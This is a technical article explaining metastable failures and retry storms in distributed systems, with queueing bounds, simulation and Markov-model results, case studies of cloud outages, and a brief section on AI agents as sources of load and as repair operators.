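# Metastable failures and retry storms in distributed systems and in populations of AI agents

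## What a metastable failure is

A metastable failure occurs when a computer system stays degraded after the disturbance that triggered the failure has ended, even though demand is at a level the system previously handled without trouble. The system's own reactions to the disturbance keep it degraded. In the most common form, called a retry storm, callers that don't get an answer in time resend their requests, and the added load keeps the answers late.

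The name comes from a short workshop paper, *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, in which Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) described a pattern they had seen while running distributed systems. These are services made up of many machines that work together over a network. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, had 15 major outages in a decade, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) attributes at least four of them to this pattern.

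### Queues, timeouts and retries

Suppose a railway app shows the next departures from a station. When a passenger opens it, the phone sends a request to a server, which looks up the trains and replies. The server's capacity is 100 requests a second. On an ordinary morning 80 arrive each second, and almost every phone gets its answer at once. A request that arrives while the server is busy waits in a queue.

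The phone cannot tell whether the server is slow, the server is dead, or a message was lost on the way. So the app waits for a fixed time, called the timeout, of say five seconds, and then gives up on the attempt. It may then send the same request again, which is called a retry. This usually helps, because the first message was lost and the second gets through. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) lists timeouts and retries among the ordinary ways engineers make systems resilient.

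Now snow stops the trains, and for one minute 200 requests arrive every second. The server completes half of them. By the end of the minute 6,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 60 seconds. The phone that sent it will have timed out after five, but the server will still do the lookup and send an answer. The engineer Marc Brooker, in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, describes this condition as "Up, but down. Working, but broken." Engineers therefore distinguish throughput, the rate at which the server completes requests, from goodput, which counts only the useful ones. In the railway example, throughput is at its full 100 requests a second, but goodput is zero.

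If no phone retries after the snow minute, arrivals drop back to 80 requests a second. The server then has spare capacity for 20 more a second, so it clears the queue in five minutes. But if every phone that times out sends one retry, arrivals double to 160 a second. That is more than the server can complete, so the queue keeps growing even though demand is back to normal.

### The framework of 2021

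Bronson and colleagues distinguish three states of a system, which Huang and colleagues restate. In the stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover from a temporary overload on its own. In the vulnerable state, the load is higher. The system can handle it as long as nothing goes wrong, but a large enough disturbance will push the system into the metastable failure state, where it is permanently overloaded and its goodput is very low. An operator who looks only at response times and error rates may not be able to tell the stable state from the vulnerable one, since users get their answers in both.

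The disturbance is called the trigger, and the feedback loop that then keeps the failure going is called the sustaining effect. In a passage that Brooker quotes, Bronson and colleagues regard this loop as the root cause of the failure because many different triggers can lead to the same failed state. A team that fixes the faulty configuration behind an outage removes one trigger, but the loop remains. Bronson and colleagues also restrict the definition to open systems with an uncontrolled source of load. The railway example meets this condition because passengers keep opening the app whether or not it works.

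Huang and colleagues quantify the framework by measuring load and capacity in the same unit, work per second. A system avoids overload only while its load is smaller than its capacity. They distinguish the organic load, which comes from clients, from the total load, which also includes everything the feedback loop adds. In these terms, the railway server is in a metastable failure when the organic load has fallen back below its capacity but the total load has not.

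Their survey of outages also led them to broaden the 2021 account. Besides a surge in requests, a trigger can be a bad software release or the loss of a rack of machines, either of which can cut capacity while demand stays flat. The sustaining effect can also reduce capacity instead of adding load. Vulnerability is a matter of degree, and whether a system enters a metastable failure depends on how vulnerable it is at the time and on the size and duration of the trigger.

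Undoing the trigger is therefore not enough to end the failure, as an example that Huang and colleagues use for another purpose shows. A database can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator puts a cache, a fast store of recent answers, in front of it. The cache handles 90 percent of requests, so the system can now serve 3,000 a second, of which 300 still reach the database. Then the cache loses its contents, and all 3,000 go to the database. If we also assume that the application saves an answer in the cache only when the database delivers it before the timeout, the cache stays empty, because the overloaded database delivers almost nothing in time. The database then stays overloaded. Repairing the cache machine undoes the trigger but doesn't end the failure, because the machine comes back empty. The operator has to limit traffic to about 300 requests a second, a tenth of what the system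 handled before, until the cache has filled.

Operators of real systems have had to intervene about as forcefully. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) note that incident reports repeatedly show that only drastic steps, such as a restart or cutting off communication, stop a failure in progress.

In the same preprint, Farahbakhsh and colleagues object to the framework itself. They argue that high latency and low goodput are symptoms, and that a definition built on overload doesn't explain the cause. They attribute the cause to what they call a metastable fault, in which components that would each recover from a shock on their own destabilize one another as they try to recover together. A metastable failure then occurs when the system keeps scheduling its work in an order that favours the destabilizing steps. In one of their cases, from a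 commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, the number of active servers oscillated endlessly. A definition that requires overload would exclude this case. The objection is fair, though overload still accounts for most of the documented cases, and the gaming incident is known only from an internal report. The definition at the start of this section, a degraded state that outlasts its trigger, covers both kinds of failure.

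### Overload, slow recovery and cascades

Many outages look like metastable failures but aren't. The most common is ordinary overload, in which service gets worse because more requests arrive than the system can complete. In a traditional overload, throughput recovers once the external shock has gone, whereas in a metastable failure it stays down (Haeberlen 2025, *Modeling Metastability*).

A slow recovery is harder to distinguish from a metastable failure. Without retries, the railway server needs five minutes to clear its queue. For more than four and a half of those minutes, every answer arrives too late because the wait is still longer than the timeout. An engineer who looks three minutes after the rush will find normal demand and no goodput, as in a metastable failure. But the queue has shrunk from 6,000 to 2,400 and will soon be gone. The engineer can therefore tell the two apart by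 checking whether the backlog is shrinking.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues produced both recovery and collapse in one simulated system. Its server could complete 35 requests per time step, 30 new requests arrived per step, and a client sent a retry after every four steps without an answer. After one surge in demand, the backlog drained, and goodput briefly rose because the server had more real work to do. After another surge, the backlog grew without limit and goodput collapsed. When to call a backlog permanent is partly a matter of judgement. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) presents a simulated queue that had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load went down. That is strong evidence of a permanent backlog, but no finite run can prove that a queue will never drain, which is one reason to use a mathematical model alongside the simulation.

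A cascading failure, in the strict sense, spreads from part to part. One server fails, its neighbours take over its traffic, and the extra traffic brings them down too. "Metastable" describes how long a failure lasts. A metastable failure can stay in a single server, and a cascade can end as soon as the first machine is back. A failure can also be both. Huang and colleagues give "cascading overload" as the sustaining effect in a Google outage of March 2019. They also list "cascading failures" among the older names that practitioners used for metastable failures, so the terms are likely to overlap in incident reports.

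Brooker, who works at Amazon Web Services, recommends the 2021 paper to anyone who builds large systems, but he thinks it "overstates its case for novelty". He points out that people in control engineering, health care and operations research know such problems well. His own colleagues had worked on them for a decade, mostly under other names, and he had given a talk on what he called bistability, in which a system can settle into either of two states, one of them useless. Huang and colleagues largely agree. They write that the phenomenon is not new and list "persistent congestion" and "death spirals" among its former names. They credit the 2021 paper with being the first to bring these different-looking failures under one framework, a smaller claim that Brooker's objection does not contradict.

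### Why operators accept the risk

Operators run systems in the vulnerable state because it is much cheaper. The operator of the cached database could stay safe against the loss of the cache by never accepting more than 300 requests a second, but that would give up nine tenths of what the system can serve. The alternative is to buy about ten times as much database capacity, most of which would stand idle whenever the cache works. Aleksey Charapko, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that operators can accept the vulnerable state if they mitigate the risk, because staying out of it requires overprovisioning, which uses machines poorly and costs a lot.

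His defence depends on the first part of his remedy, which is to understand the environment, the algorithms and the workload. Huang and colleagues doubt that operators of large systems can do this well enough. They say nobody has a good way to work out what happens to a complex system in the vulnerable state if load rises, a downstream service slows or messages get bigger, so the choice of how vulnerable to be is "a best guess". There is little to dispute in the economics, but it remains unclear whether an operator can know how close the system is to a metastable failure.

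Brooker adds that ordinary good management can push a system closer to that edge. Suppose a team that reviews its error rate every week adds more retries and sees the rate fall. The service has improved on most days, but the same change can turn a small outage into a lasting retry storm, and the team won't see this risk in its weekly figures until a storm happens. Bronson and colleagues, whom he quotes, similarly argue that any optimisation that helps only in the common case leads operators to run the system further above the threshold at which it becomes vulnerable.

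### Agents as callers

The callers so far have been simple programs. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by a surrounding program, which gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a search engine, a file store and a booking service. The model writes its next action as a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies the inputs. The surrounding program sends the call to the service and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The loop continues until the task is finished or some limit stops it. One such run, with all its model calls and tool calls, is a session. When a tool call returns an error, or nothing, the surrounding program can repeat the same call, much as the railway app does. Or the model can read the error and replan, for instance by rewording the query, switching tools or trying another route to the goal.

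Agents already encounter metastable failures when they repair running services. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that diagnose and fix faults in such services, includes problems in which a trigger pushes an application into a lasting loop of memory clean-up and an unnoticed constraint in the infrastructure keeps it there. The agents reliably found the part of the trigger that lay in the application. They almost never found the constraint, and none worked out how the two interacted, although some occasionally relieved the symptoms. These results cover agents only as operators and don't show how they behave as a source of load.

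Agents that retry and replan could also produce metastable failures, depending largely on how much extra work a failed call creates and where that work goes. The services they call may well be running in the vulnerable state, and agents react to a failed call with more work. But the 2021 definition requires an uncontrolled source of load, and an agent that waits for each result before making its next call will slow down when the service does. Replanning could help or hurt, because an agent that switches tools relieves the service that failed but adds load to another.

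## How retries keep a server overloaded

Bronson and colleagues illustrate the retry storm with a database that can answer 300 queries a second and normally receives 280. Callers retry a query once if it times out. When a short fault makes the queries time out, the retries double the load to 560 queries a second. The database stays overloaded after the fault ends because queries keep timing out and callers keep retrying them.

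### From a short stall to a lasting overload

Suppose callers wait one second for an answer, and the database answers queries in the order they arrive. The fault is a ten-second stall, during which queries keep arriving but the database answers none.

In those ten seconds callers send 2,800 new queries. After the first second they also send 2,520 retries. When the database resumes work, 5,320 queries are waiting, and it needs almost 18 seconds to process them.

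A query that arrives at this point will wait 18 seconds, but its caller gives up after one second and sends it again. Every new query therefore becomes two. The database receives 560 queries a second and completes 300, so the backlog grows by 260 a second. This lengthens the wait, and the next callers time out too.

As in the railway example, the database now spends its whole capacity on callers who have left, and goodput is zero.

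Without retries, the same stall would have disrupted service for about two minutes:

| Time since the stall ended | Queries waiting, no retries | Wait for a new query | Queries waiting, one retry | Wait for a new query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2,800 | 9 s | 5,320 | 18 s |
| 60 s | 1,600 | 5 s | 20,920 | 70 s |
| 120 s | 400 | 1.3 s | 36,520 | 122 s |

A stall of half a second would have caused no retries, because no caller would have waited a full second. On these figures, a stall of 1.1 seconds is enough to start the loop, and the backlog then grows by 260 queries a second, the same rate as after a ten-second stall.

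### The load that retries can sustain

Callers usually stop after a fixed number of retries, which limits how much load a retry storm can add. Let L be the rate at which new requests arrive, C the server's capacity, and R the maximum number of retries per request. Each request can lead to at most R + 1 attempts. Engineers call the number of attempts per request the work amplification.

Suppose that (R + 1)L is smaller than C. In the long run, new requests bring at most (R + 1)L attempts a second, and the requests left over from the fault can add only a fixed number more. The server completes attempts faster than they arrive, so the backlog shrinks. Once the wait has dropped below the timeout, the retries stop. Retries alone can therefore sustain an overload only if

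(R + 1) × L > C, or equivalently L > C / (R + 1).

With one retry and a capacity of 300 queries a second, the database recovers from a fault of any length if its load is below 150 queries a second. Above that load a metastable failure is possible, and the operator in the example runs the database at 280.

The bound guarantees that the server eventually recovers, but recovery can be slow. At a load of 140, the ten-second stall leaves 2,660 queries waiting. While every caller retries, 280 attempts arrive each second and the database completes 300, so the backlog shrinks by only 20 a second. It takes about two minutes for answers to start arriving in time again.

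Each additional retry lowers the limit, from 150 to 100 with two retries per query and to 75 with three. The bound quantifies the hidden harm of extra retries that Brooker warns about. If callers retry indefinitely, no load is safe. The same arithmetic applies to servers that run language models. Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* that calls arriving at 0.6 times capacity, with four attempts each, offer 2.4 times what the server can complete.

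When applying the bound, C has to be the capacity during the overload, which can be lower than under light load if a long queue makes each request take more work to handle. R has to include every layer of software that retries. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* gives an example with two servers in a row, inspired by an industrial service. The front server receives one request every two seconds and passes it to the back server, which can complete 2.8 requests a second. The example allows up to five retries at the front server and three at the back one.

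If the front server's retries each start a new round at the back server, one request can lead to 6 × 4 = 24 attempts there, or 12 a second. Counting only the back server's three retries would give at most two attempts a second, well within its capacity. The model does predict trouble, since its mixing time, roughly the time a system needs to lose all trace of its starting state, is ten million seconds, or almost four months. The load in this example is less than a fifth of capacity, so low utilisation alone does not protect a server.

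### A queue that stays full

The main example in the same paper is a single server that completes 10 requests a second on average, while 9.5 arrive. Callers wait nine seconds and retry up to three times, so each request can be sent up to four times. The bound is therefore 10 / 4 = 2.5 requests a second, and the normal load is almost four times that.

The simulation is stable for the first 200 seconds, with 9.5 arrivals a second. Arrivals then jump to 20 a second for 200 seconds and return to 9.5. The queue fills during the spike and is still full when the run ends 600 seconds later.

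So little of the server's work is useful because most answers arrive about a second too late. The queue holds about 100 requests and the server completes 10 a second, so a request that joins a full queue waits about ten seconds, but its caller gives up after nine. By the time an answer arrives, the caller has already sent another copy of the request, which takes the next free place in the queue and will probably be answered too late as well.

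A much shorter spike would probably have been enough. Such a system holds 19 requests on average, according to standard queueing theory. At 20 arrivals a second, that number grows by 10 a second, so the wait reaches nine seconds after about seven seconds of extra load.

### Requests in the queue and requests in orbit

To find the point at which the queue stops recovering, the paper replaces the simulation with a continuous-time Markov chain, a model that jumps between states at random, at rates that depend only on its current state. The state consists of the number of requests at the server, including the one it is working on, and the number that have timed out and are waiting for a retry, which queueing theorists call the orbit.

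Without retries, there is no orbit, and the model reduces to the simplest textbook queue. Requests join at 9.5 a second and leave at 10 whether the queue holds five requests or ninety, so the queue tends to shrink at every length. A full queue of 100 empties in about 200 seconds. If arrivals exceeded 10 a second, the queue would tend to grow at every length. The tendency doesn't reverse at any length in either case, so the queue cannot have both a healthy state and a stuck one at the same load. Timeouts alone don't change this, because they make late answers worthless but don't affect how many requests join or leave.

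Retries make the arrival rate depend on the queue length. In the table, u is the number of requests at the server, v is the number in orbit, T is the timeout, and r is the probability that a new attempt will time out. The model sets r to the probability that the server completes at most u requests within T, so r rises as the queue grows. The letter a stands for R / (R + 1), the share of timed-out attempts that lead to another attempt. With three retries (R = 3), a is three quarters.

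| Event | Change | Rate per second |
|---|---|---|
| A request arrives that the server will answer in time | u + 1 | L(1 − r) |
| A request arrives that will time out | u + 1, v + 1 | L × r |
| The server completes an attempt | u − 1 | C |
| A retry joins the queue and will succeed | u + 1, v − 1 | a × v(1 − r) / T |
| A retry joins the queue and will time out again | u + 1 | a × v × r / T |
| A caller gives up for good | v − 1 | (1 − a)v / T |

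The paper plots these rates as a field of arrows, with the queue on the horizontal axis and the orbit on the vertical one. Each arrow points in the direction the system is most likely to move. Near the lower left corner, where both numbers are small, the arrows point down and to the left, so the queue and the orbit clear. Further out, they point up and to the right, towards a full queue with many retries. A load spike can move the system from the first region to the second, where it tends to move away from recovery even after the spike ends.

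The rates in the table determine the point at which recovery gives way to growing overload. The server has spare capacity for 0.5 requests a second. Six requests in orbit produce exactly that many retries, so the queue tends to grow when there are more than six. The orbit stays at six only if about 6.7 percent of attempts time out. If fewer time out, the spare capacity absorbs the retries and the disturbance fades, but with more timeouts, the queue and the orbit make each other grow.

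In general, the critical share of timeouts is

(R + 1) / R × (1 − L / C).

A share cannot exceed 100 percent, and the formula stays below 100 percent only if (R + 1)L is greater than C. The model therefore gives the same bound as the counting argument, but it also shows how vulnerability changes above that bound. In the database example, loads of 160 and 280 both exceed the limit of 150. At 160, retries can sustain the overload only if more than 93 percent of attempts time out. The critical share falls to about 13 percent at 280.

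### How long is too long

A simple estimate of the dangerous queue length is the timeout multiplied by capacity. In the example, that is 9 seconds × 10 requests per second = 90 requests. A request with 90 others ahead of it waits nine seconds on average, which is as long as the timeout.

The published results are near this estimate but vary. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* gives the queue length at which the arrows turn as about 65 in one passage and about 100 in another. The predicted recovery time rises sharply once the queue has room for about 75 requests. In a separate test of the formal definition, the system is metastable at every queue limit above 90.

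Some of the spread arises because service times are random, so some callers time out before the average wait reaches nine seconds. By the model's formula, about 6 percent of new attempts already time out at a queue of 75, close to the critical 6.7 percent. The rest of the spread may come from calibration. The original model did not match the simulation well, so the paper adjusted two of its parameters to fit, setting arrivals at 9.43 a second and the timeout at 10.54 seconds. Those values move the balance point from about 75 to about 90. Multiplying the timeout by the server's capacity therefore gives a good first estimate of where trouble starts, though on a server this close to capacity it can start at a somewhat shorter queue.

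Farahbakhsh and colleagues have a more basic reservation about Markov chains. What a Markov chain does next depends only on its current state, but in their experience a system's history also matters, for instance through the order of requests in a queue. Two queues of the same length can behave differently if one contains mostly new requests and the other mostly old copies. Farahbakhsh and colleagues therefore draw their arrows from many runs of a simulated program. For a retry storm on a server with room for 500 requests, their picture also has one region that leads to recovery and another that leads to saturation. The two methods agree on this overall pattern, although the need for calibration supports the group's reservation about exact numbers.

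*Formal Analysis* proves that in its single-server Markov chain model, even a full queue will eventually drain with probability one. The failure is metastable because draining takes vastly longer than the system's ordinary ups and downs. This gap appears in the eigenvalues of the table of rates, which describe how quickly the effect of the chain's starting state fades. One eigenvalue is always zero. If a second is close to zero, the chain can stay for a very long time in a state that it will eventually leave. This is why engineers can use recovery time to gauge how close a system is to a metastable failure.

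### Why exceeding the bound is not enough

A system that exceeds the bound may still recover. In the simulation, the same queue clears quickly after an operator throttles it, that is, admits fewer new requests, reducing arrivals from 9.5 to 8 a second. The bound allows the overload to continue at this rate, because four attempts per request would still come to 32 a second, more than three times the server's capacity.

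Reducing new requests from 9.5 to 8 a second raises the spare capacity from 0.5 to 2 requests a second and the critical share of timeouts from 6.7 to about 27 percent. The model also limits the orbit to 20 requests, which can produce at most 1.7 retries a second. With 8 new requests a second, the total is at most 9.7, just below capacity, so the queue tends to shrink from any starting point. With 9.5, the same orbit could bring the total to 11.2, which is above capacity.

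The model's recovery at 8 a second is therefore partly due to the limit on the orbit, a modelling choice that wouldn't exist on a real server. The simulation also recovers, and it is better evidence here because it follows each attempt individually. Still, the figure of 8 is specific to this server, with this timeout and this queue, and isn't a general rule.

Across a wider range of settings, the paper finds metastable behaviour at arrival rates between 9 and 10.5 requests a second, far above the bound of 2.5. It also varies the timeout and finds the problem between 5 and 10 seconds. The upper limit is 10 because a full queue of 100 clears in ten seconds, so callers who wait longer usually get their answer. With a timeout well below five seconds, the model has no healthy state to return to, and the overload needs no lasting trigger.

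Isaacs and colleagues show the effect of the queue limit more directly. Their server completes 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. The timeout is five seconds, and callers retry up to five times, so the bound is only 1.7 requests a second. In the simulation, they send the normal load for five minutes, triple it for ten minutes, and return it to normal for half an hour.

In two runs that differ only in queue size, the server recovers when the queue has room for 35 requests but never recovers when it has room for 150. A full queue of 150 means a wait of 15 seconds, three times the timeout. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so every request that gets a place is likely to be answered before its caller times out and retries. Places beyond timeout times capacity, here 50, mostly hold requests whose callers will time out before getting an answer.

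These are simulations of a very simple server, and only the case with 150 places was also tested on real machines. The test ran on Amazon's infrastructure, using a production communication framework and a stand-in service that sleeps instead of doing any work. The service got stuck there too, but after the surge the proportion of requests that were retries was 20 percent higher than in the simulation, for reasons not yet known. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it also suggests that simulations may underestimate how many retries a real system produces.

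The bound is a safe limit, but it can be much lower than necessary. An operator who relied on it alone to rescue the server with 9.5 arrivals a second would cut traffic to below 2.5 a second, when 8 was enough in the simulation. To use the capacity in between, the operator needs to know more about the queue, the timeout and the callers, and has to model or test the system to find the rate at which traffic becomes unsafe.

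### The order in which the server works

Retries can keep a server overloaded even when callers accept late answers. In the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, 30 new requests arrive per time step, the server can complete 35, and callers retry every four steps until they get an answer. The server still collapses after a large enough surge, because it spends its capacity on copies of requests it has already answered.

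The server keeps original requests and retries in a single queue and handles them in order of arrival. A request that joins behind 140 others waits four steps, long enough for its caller to send a copy. If the queue is longer than that, 30 new requests per step lead to at least 30 copies, so the server receives at least 60 attempts per step and can process only 35. The caller stops retrying once the server answers the original request, but the copy stays in the queue and the server later processes it too. If the wait reaches eight steps, there are two copies of each request. As the wait grows, copies take up more of the server's time, and fewer callers get their first answer in each step.

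Farahbakhsh and colleagues therefore attribute much of the failure to the order in which the server handles requests. They suggest that the server keep retries in a separate queue and serve original requests first. It can complete 35 requests per step and only 30 new ones arrive, so it could answer all new requests promptly and use the remaining capacity for the backlog. Callers who get prompt answers don't retry, so duplicate requests would eventually stop arriving. They argue that this can prevent the failure without the extra delay of backoff, in which callers wait longer before each further retry.

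The proposed remedy doesn't change the load, the capacity or the number of retries that callers may send. The bound depends only on those three quantities, so it is the same for a server that collapses and one that recovers. The remedy requires the server to tell retries from original requests, which it can do only if callers mark their retries or send an identifier that stays the same across attempts.

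## What real outages show, and loops other than retries

Most of the servers described so far were simulated. To learn how real systems fail, Huang and colleagues read hundreds of reports that companies published about their own outages. Their main source was the large cloud providers, whose customers expect an explanation. The other reports came from smaller companies, online collections of post-mortems and weekly outage digests.

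They looked for a temporary trigger, a sustaining effect, and typical remedies, especially load shedding, in which operators refuse some requests so that the system can complete the others. They found 21 cases in the public reports and added one from inside Twitter, where two of the researchers worked, for a total of 22 failures at 11 organisations.

Retries sustained more than half of the 21 published failures. One of these was an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2021 that lasted more than nine hours. According to AWS, an automatic attempt to add capacity set off a surge of connections that overwhelmed the devices linking two of its networks. The resulting delays led to more connection attempts and retries, which kept the devices congested.

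Engineers' errors, including previously unnoticed bugs, triggered about 45 percent of the failures. Load spikes played a part in about 35 percent, and 45 percent had more than one trigger. In an Azure outage in July 2021, for example, engineers released faulty code without proper testing on the Friday before a holiday weekend. The code used extra processor time, but weekend traffic was too low for the lost capacity to cause visible harm. When traffic returned to normal, requests began to time out.

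Of the outages with a reported duration, 35 percent lasted between 4 and 10 hours, the most common range. One at IBM lasted more than three days. Operators shed load in over half of the cases, but without understanding the feedback loop, they had little way to know how much to shed.

Some repairs made later failures worse. After an outage in April 2013, Spotify's engineers added logging to the code that handles failed requests, to understand the retries. In June the extra logging made each retry use more resources and helped sustain the next outage. After its SimpleDB database failed in 2014, AWS decided that storage servers should keep retrying a locking service instead of giving up. A year later, persistent retries by storage servers overloaded another AWS database, DynamoDB. Huang and colleagues treat the two AWS outages as examples of the same mistake, although they give no evidence that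 the 2014 decision affected DynamoDB.

### What public reports cannot show

The survey's figure of at least 4 in 15 major AWS outages comes from a selective record. AWS publishes a summary only when an outage has a broad and significant impact on customers. Its list has exactly 15 entries from April 2011 to December 2021, presumably the ones the survey counts. A failure that outlasts its trigger has more time to do damage on that scale, so the share among all AWS failures, including small ones, is probably lower than 4 in 15.

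Other gaps in the record cause metastable failures to be undercounted. The Twitter failure set off internal alerts but never came close to an outage, so no outsider would have heard of it. Many published reports are also too brief to reveal a feedback loop. The survey is good evidence that metastable failures recur among severe outages, but nobody can use it to calculate how often an ordinary service will have one.

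Huang and colleagues had to judge individual cases, and they mark several as only plausible. One case doesn't meet their own definition. A database cluster running at 10 to 30 percent of capacity suffered a large load spike and a wave of retries, but recovered by itself once the spike ended. They use it elsewhere in the paper as an example of the stable state.

A post-mortem also can't show what would have happened without the repair. Operators don't leave a broken service alone to see whether it recovers, so a failure that looks permanent may have been one that would have cleared slowly on its own. To find out, researchers have to reproduce the failure on a system that nobody depends on.

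### Loops that add load and loops that cut capacity

Huang and colleagues sort metastable failures into four classes. The trigger can either add load or cut capacity, and so can the sustaining effect:

| | The loop adds load | The loop cuts capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **The trigger adds load** | Spotify, April 2013: a load spike, then retries | Twitter: a load test, then garbage collection |
| **The trigger cuts capacity** | A database short of processor time, then retries | A cache that loses its contents and cannot refill |

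The database example in the lower left cell comes from an experiment with MongoDB, a widely used product. Clients sent about 6,200 requests a second, waited three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The database soon recovered when Huang and colleagues took away 78 percent of the main server's processor time for ten seconds, but it didn't recover when they took away 80 percent. Attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, and goodput fell by about 90 percent. The same 80 percent cut did no lasting harm if it ended after nine seconds, or if the normal load was 30 percent lower. Four runs are too few to locate the boundary exactly, but they show that a slightly larger or longer disturbance may be enough to cause a lasting failure.

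The classes also lead to a more general version of the safe limit for retries. Let L be the normal load and C the normal capacity. Let a be the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and b the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. The system always recovers if

L < C / (a × b).

For a pure retry storm with at most R retries, a is R + 1 and b is 1, which gives the earlier bound. If callers retry twice and the overload also halves the server's capacity, a is 3 and b is 2, so the safe load is only a sixth of normal capacity. A strict limit on retries therefore does not protect a service whose capacity shrinks under overload.

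### Garbage collection at Twitter

In languages such as Java, a background process called the garbage collector frees memory that a program no longer needs. At Twitter, garbage collection kept a core service in a metastable failure, although the service had been running for several years and its engineers had tuned it well.

The trigger was a planned test at peak load on a busy day. The share of successful requests began to fall at about minute 48. Operators shed load three times, starting at minute 83. During the second round, from minute 106 to 118, the load was more than 20 percent lower than at minute 40, yet the queue was more than 50 percent longer and the collector was busier. The success rate stayed below the company's target until operators restarted the service.

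Every request in the system holds data in memory. When the queue grows, the garbage collector has more data to examine and less free memory to work with, so it runs for longer. This takes processor time away from the requests, which then take longer to finish, so the queue grows further even if no client retries.

The production data show only that queue length, collection time and delay rise together, which could have some other explanation. Huang and colleagues therefore wrote a small Java program in which each job used about a megabyte of memory. When they raised the request rate and then lowered it, the queue and the collection time stayed high. They also halted the program for varying lengths of time. At high request rates even a short halt started a lasting failure, while at low rates the program usually recovered.

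Raising the memory limit from 256 to 384 megabytes let the program withstand longer halts and higher request rates, but it could still fail. Similar incidents had recurred many times at Twitter. Depending on which symptom they noticed, Twitter's engineers sped up the services behind the queue, gave the program more memory or added servers. Each of these measures also made the service less vulnerable without removing the loop.

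### A cache that cannot refill

Huang and colleagues also built a real system to test the case in which overload keeps a database's cache empty. They used standard parts: a web application, a MySQL database of 34.6 million entries and a cache about a fifteenth of the database's size. The application gave up on a request after one second and cached an answer only if it arrived within that second.

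They deleted the most popular entries from the cache and counted the run as a metastable failure if the system had not recovered after an hour. They concede that a cache should refill eventually as long as some answers still arrive in time, but an hour-long outage is bad enough for most companies. At low request rates, the system recovered even when they emptied the whole cache. As the rate rose, smaller losses were enough to cause a lasting failure. With a timeout of two seconds instead of one, the system withstood larger losses because more of the slow answers arrived in time to be cached.

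A cache that answers a larger share of requests can make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on how much traffic the operator accepts. Huang and colleagues compared a workload in which the cache answered about 80 percent of requests with one in which it answered about 95 percent. At the same request rate, the system with the 95 percent share recovered more easily, because a few popular entries made up most of its requests and only those had to return to the cache. But a higher share also lets the operator accept far more traffic, more than the database could handle without the cache. If a cache that answers 99 percent of requests fails, the load on the database rises a hundredfold, and automatic scaling may not add machines fast enough.

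### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a more recent outage, which began with a fault in one AWS service and continued in another after engineers had repaired the first. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, a bug in the software that maintains DynamoDB's network addresses left the database's address record for Northern Virginia empty, so nothing could open a new connection through that address. Engineers restored the record by 2:25 a.m.

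EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, did not recover when DynamoDB did. An EC2 management program holds a lease on each physical server, a claim that expires unless the program renews it every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out during the outage. Virtual machines already running continued to work, but EC2 could start new ones only on servers with a valid lease.

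When DynamoDB came back, the manager began re-establishing leases across the fleet. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure queued another. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and reports that the manager made no progress. AWS engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work at 4:14 and began restarting the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again, three hours after the original fault had ended.

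AWS doesn't use the term metastable failure, but its account fits the term well. The manager remained stuck for almost two hours after DynamoDB had recovered, and freeing it took an intervention. Retries again sustained the overload, but here they came from the manager repeating its own unfinished work, not from customers. The trigger created the original backlog, since the manager normally renews leases that are still valid. That backlog would have shrunk, even if slowly, had the attempts to clear it not expired before they finished.

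The next delay that morning looks more like a slow recovery. Another program had to send network settings to the new virtual machines, and it had a large backlog from the hours when EC2 was stuck. Engineers reduced its load, and delays were back to normal by 10:36.

Meanwhile AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, were removing healthy machines from service. They were running health checks on new virtual machines that the network could not yet reach properly. These checks alternately failed and passed, so the load balancers kept taking machines out of service and putting them back. The repeated changes also overloaded the health-checking system, and its delays set off an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36. The network delays had not ended by then, so we can't know whether this loop would have outlasted them.

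The event lasted fourteen and a half hours, but the DynamoDB fault lasted less than three. This report is unusually detailed but still leaves gaps. *What caused the large AWS outage?*, in the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, asks whether the bug had occurred before and, if so, what happened. An answer would show whether the system had already survived the same trigger, and so how vulnerable it was.

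### Parts that destabilise one another

Farahbakhsh and colleagues find the four classes too superficial. They point out that the retries in a retry storm both add load and reduce useful capacity. Huang and colleagues allow for both effects at once, but their framework treats the amplification as a given quantity and does not explain which components interact to produce it, or how.

The alternative account starts with components that recover on their own. Farahbakhsh and colleagues assign each component a number, called its potential, which is zero in a good state and measures how far the component is from one. The component's own actions never increase it. For a server, the potential could be the number of waiting requests beyond what the server can process in one step. For software that sends requests, it could be the number of unanswered requests above some normal level. A component is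 stabilising if its potential falls to zero and stays there as long as its surroundings behave well enough.

A metastable fault is a cycle of stabilising components in which each can raise the next one's potential or stop it from falling. In a retry storm, the sender retries and the server works through its queue, as each would have to do to recover alone. But the retries lengthen the queue, and the server answers old copies of requests, which doesn't shorten the sender's list of unanswered ones.

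Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, in their model, no metastable failure can occur without such a cycle. But a system with a metastable fault may run for years without trouble. Whether the fault leads to a failure depends on scheduling, which here covers the order of requests in a queue, the length of timers and how the operating system shares out the processor.

Engineers could use the theorem to rule out danger by checking one pair of components at a time. But they first have to find a suitable potential for each component, and it is an open question whether every self-stabilising system has one. They also have to include the right components. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite an incident in which the air conditioning failed and a server overheated. A thermal manager put the server to sleep, and the load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. An engineer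 who modelled only requests and queues would have missed this loop, because room temperature was part of it.

### The oscillating cluster manager

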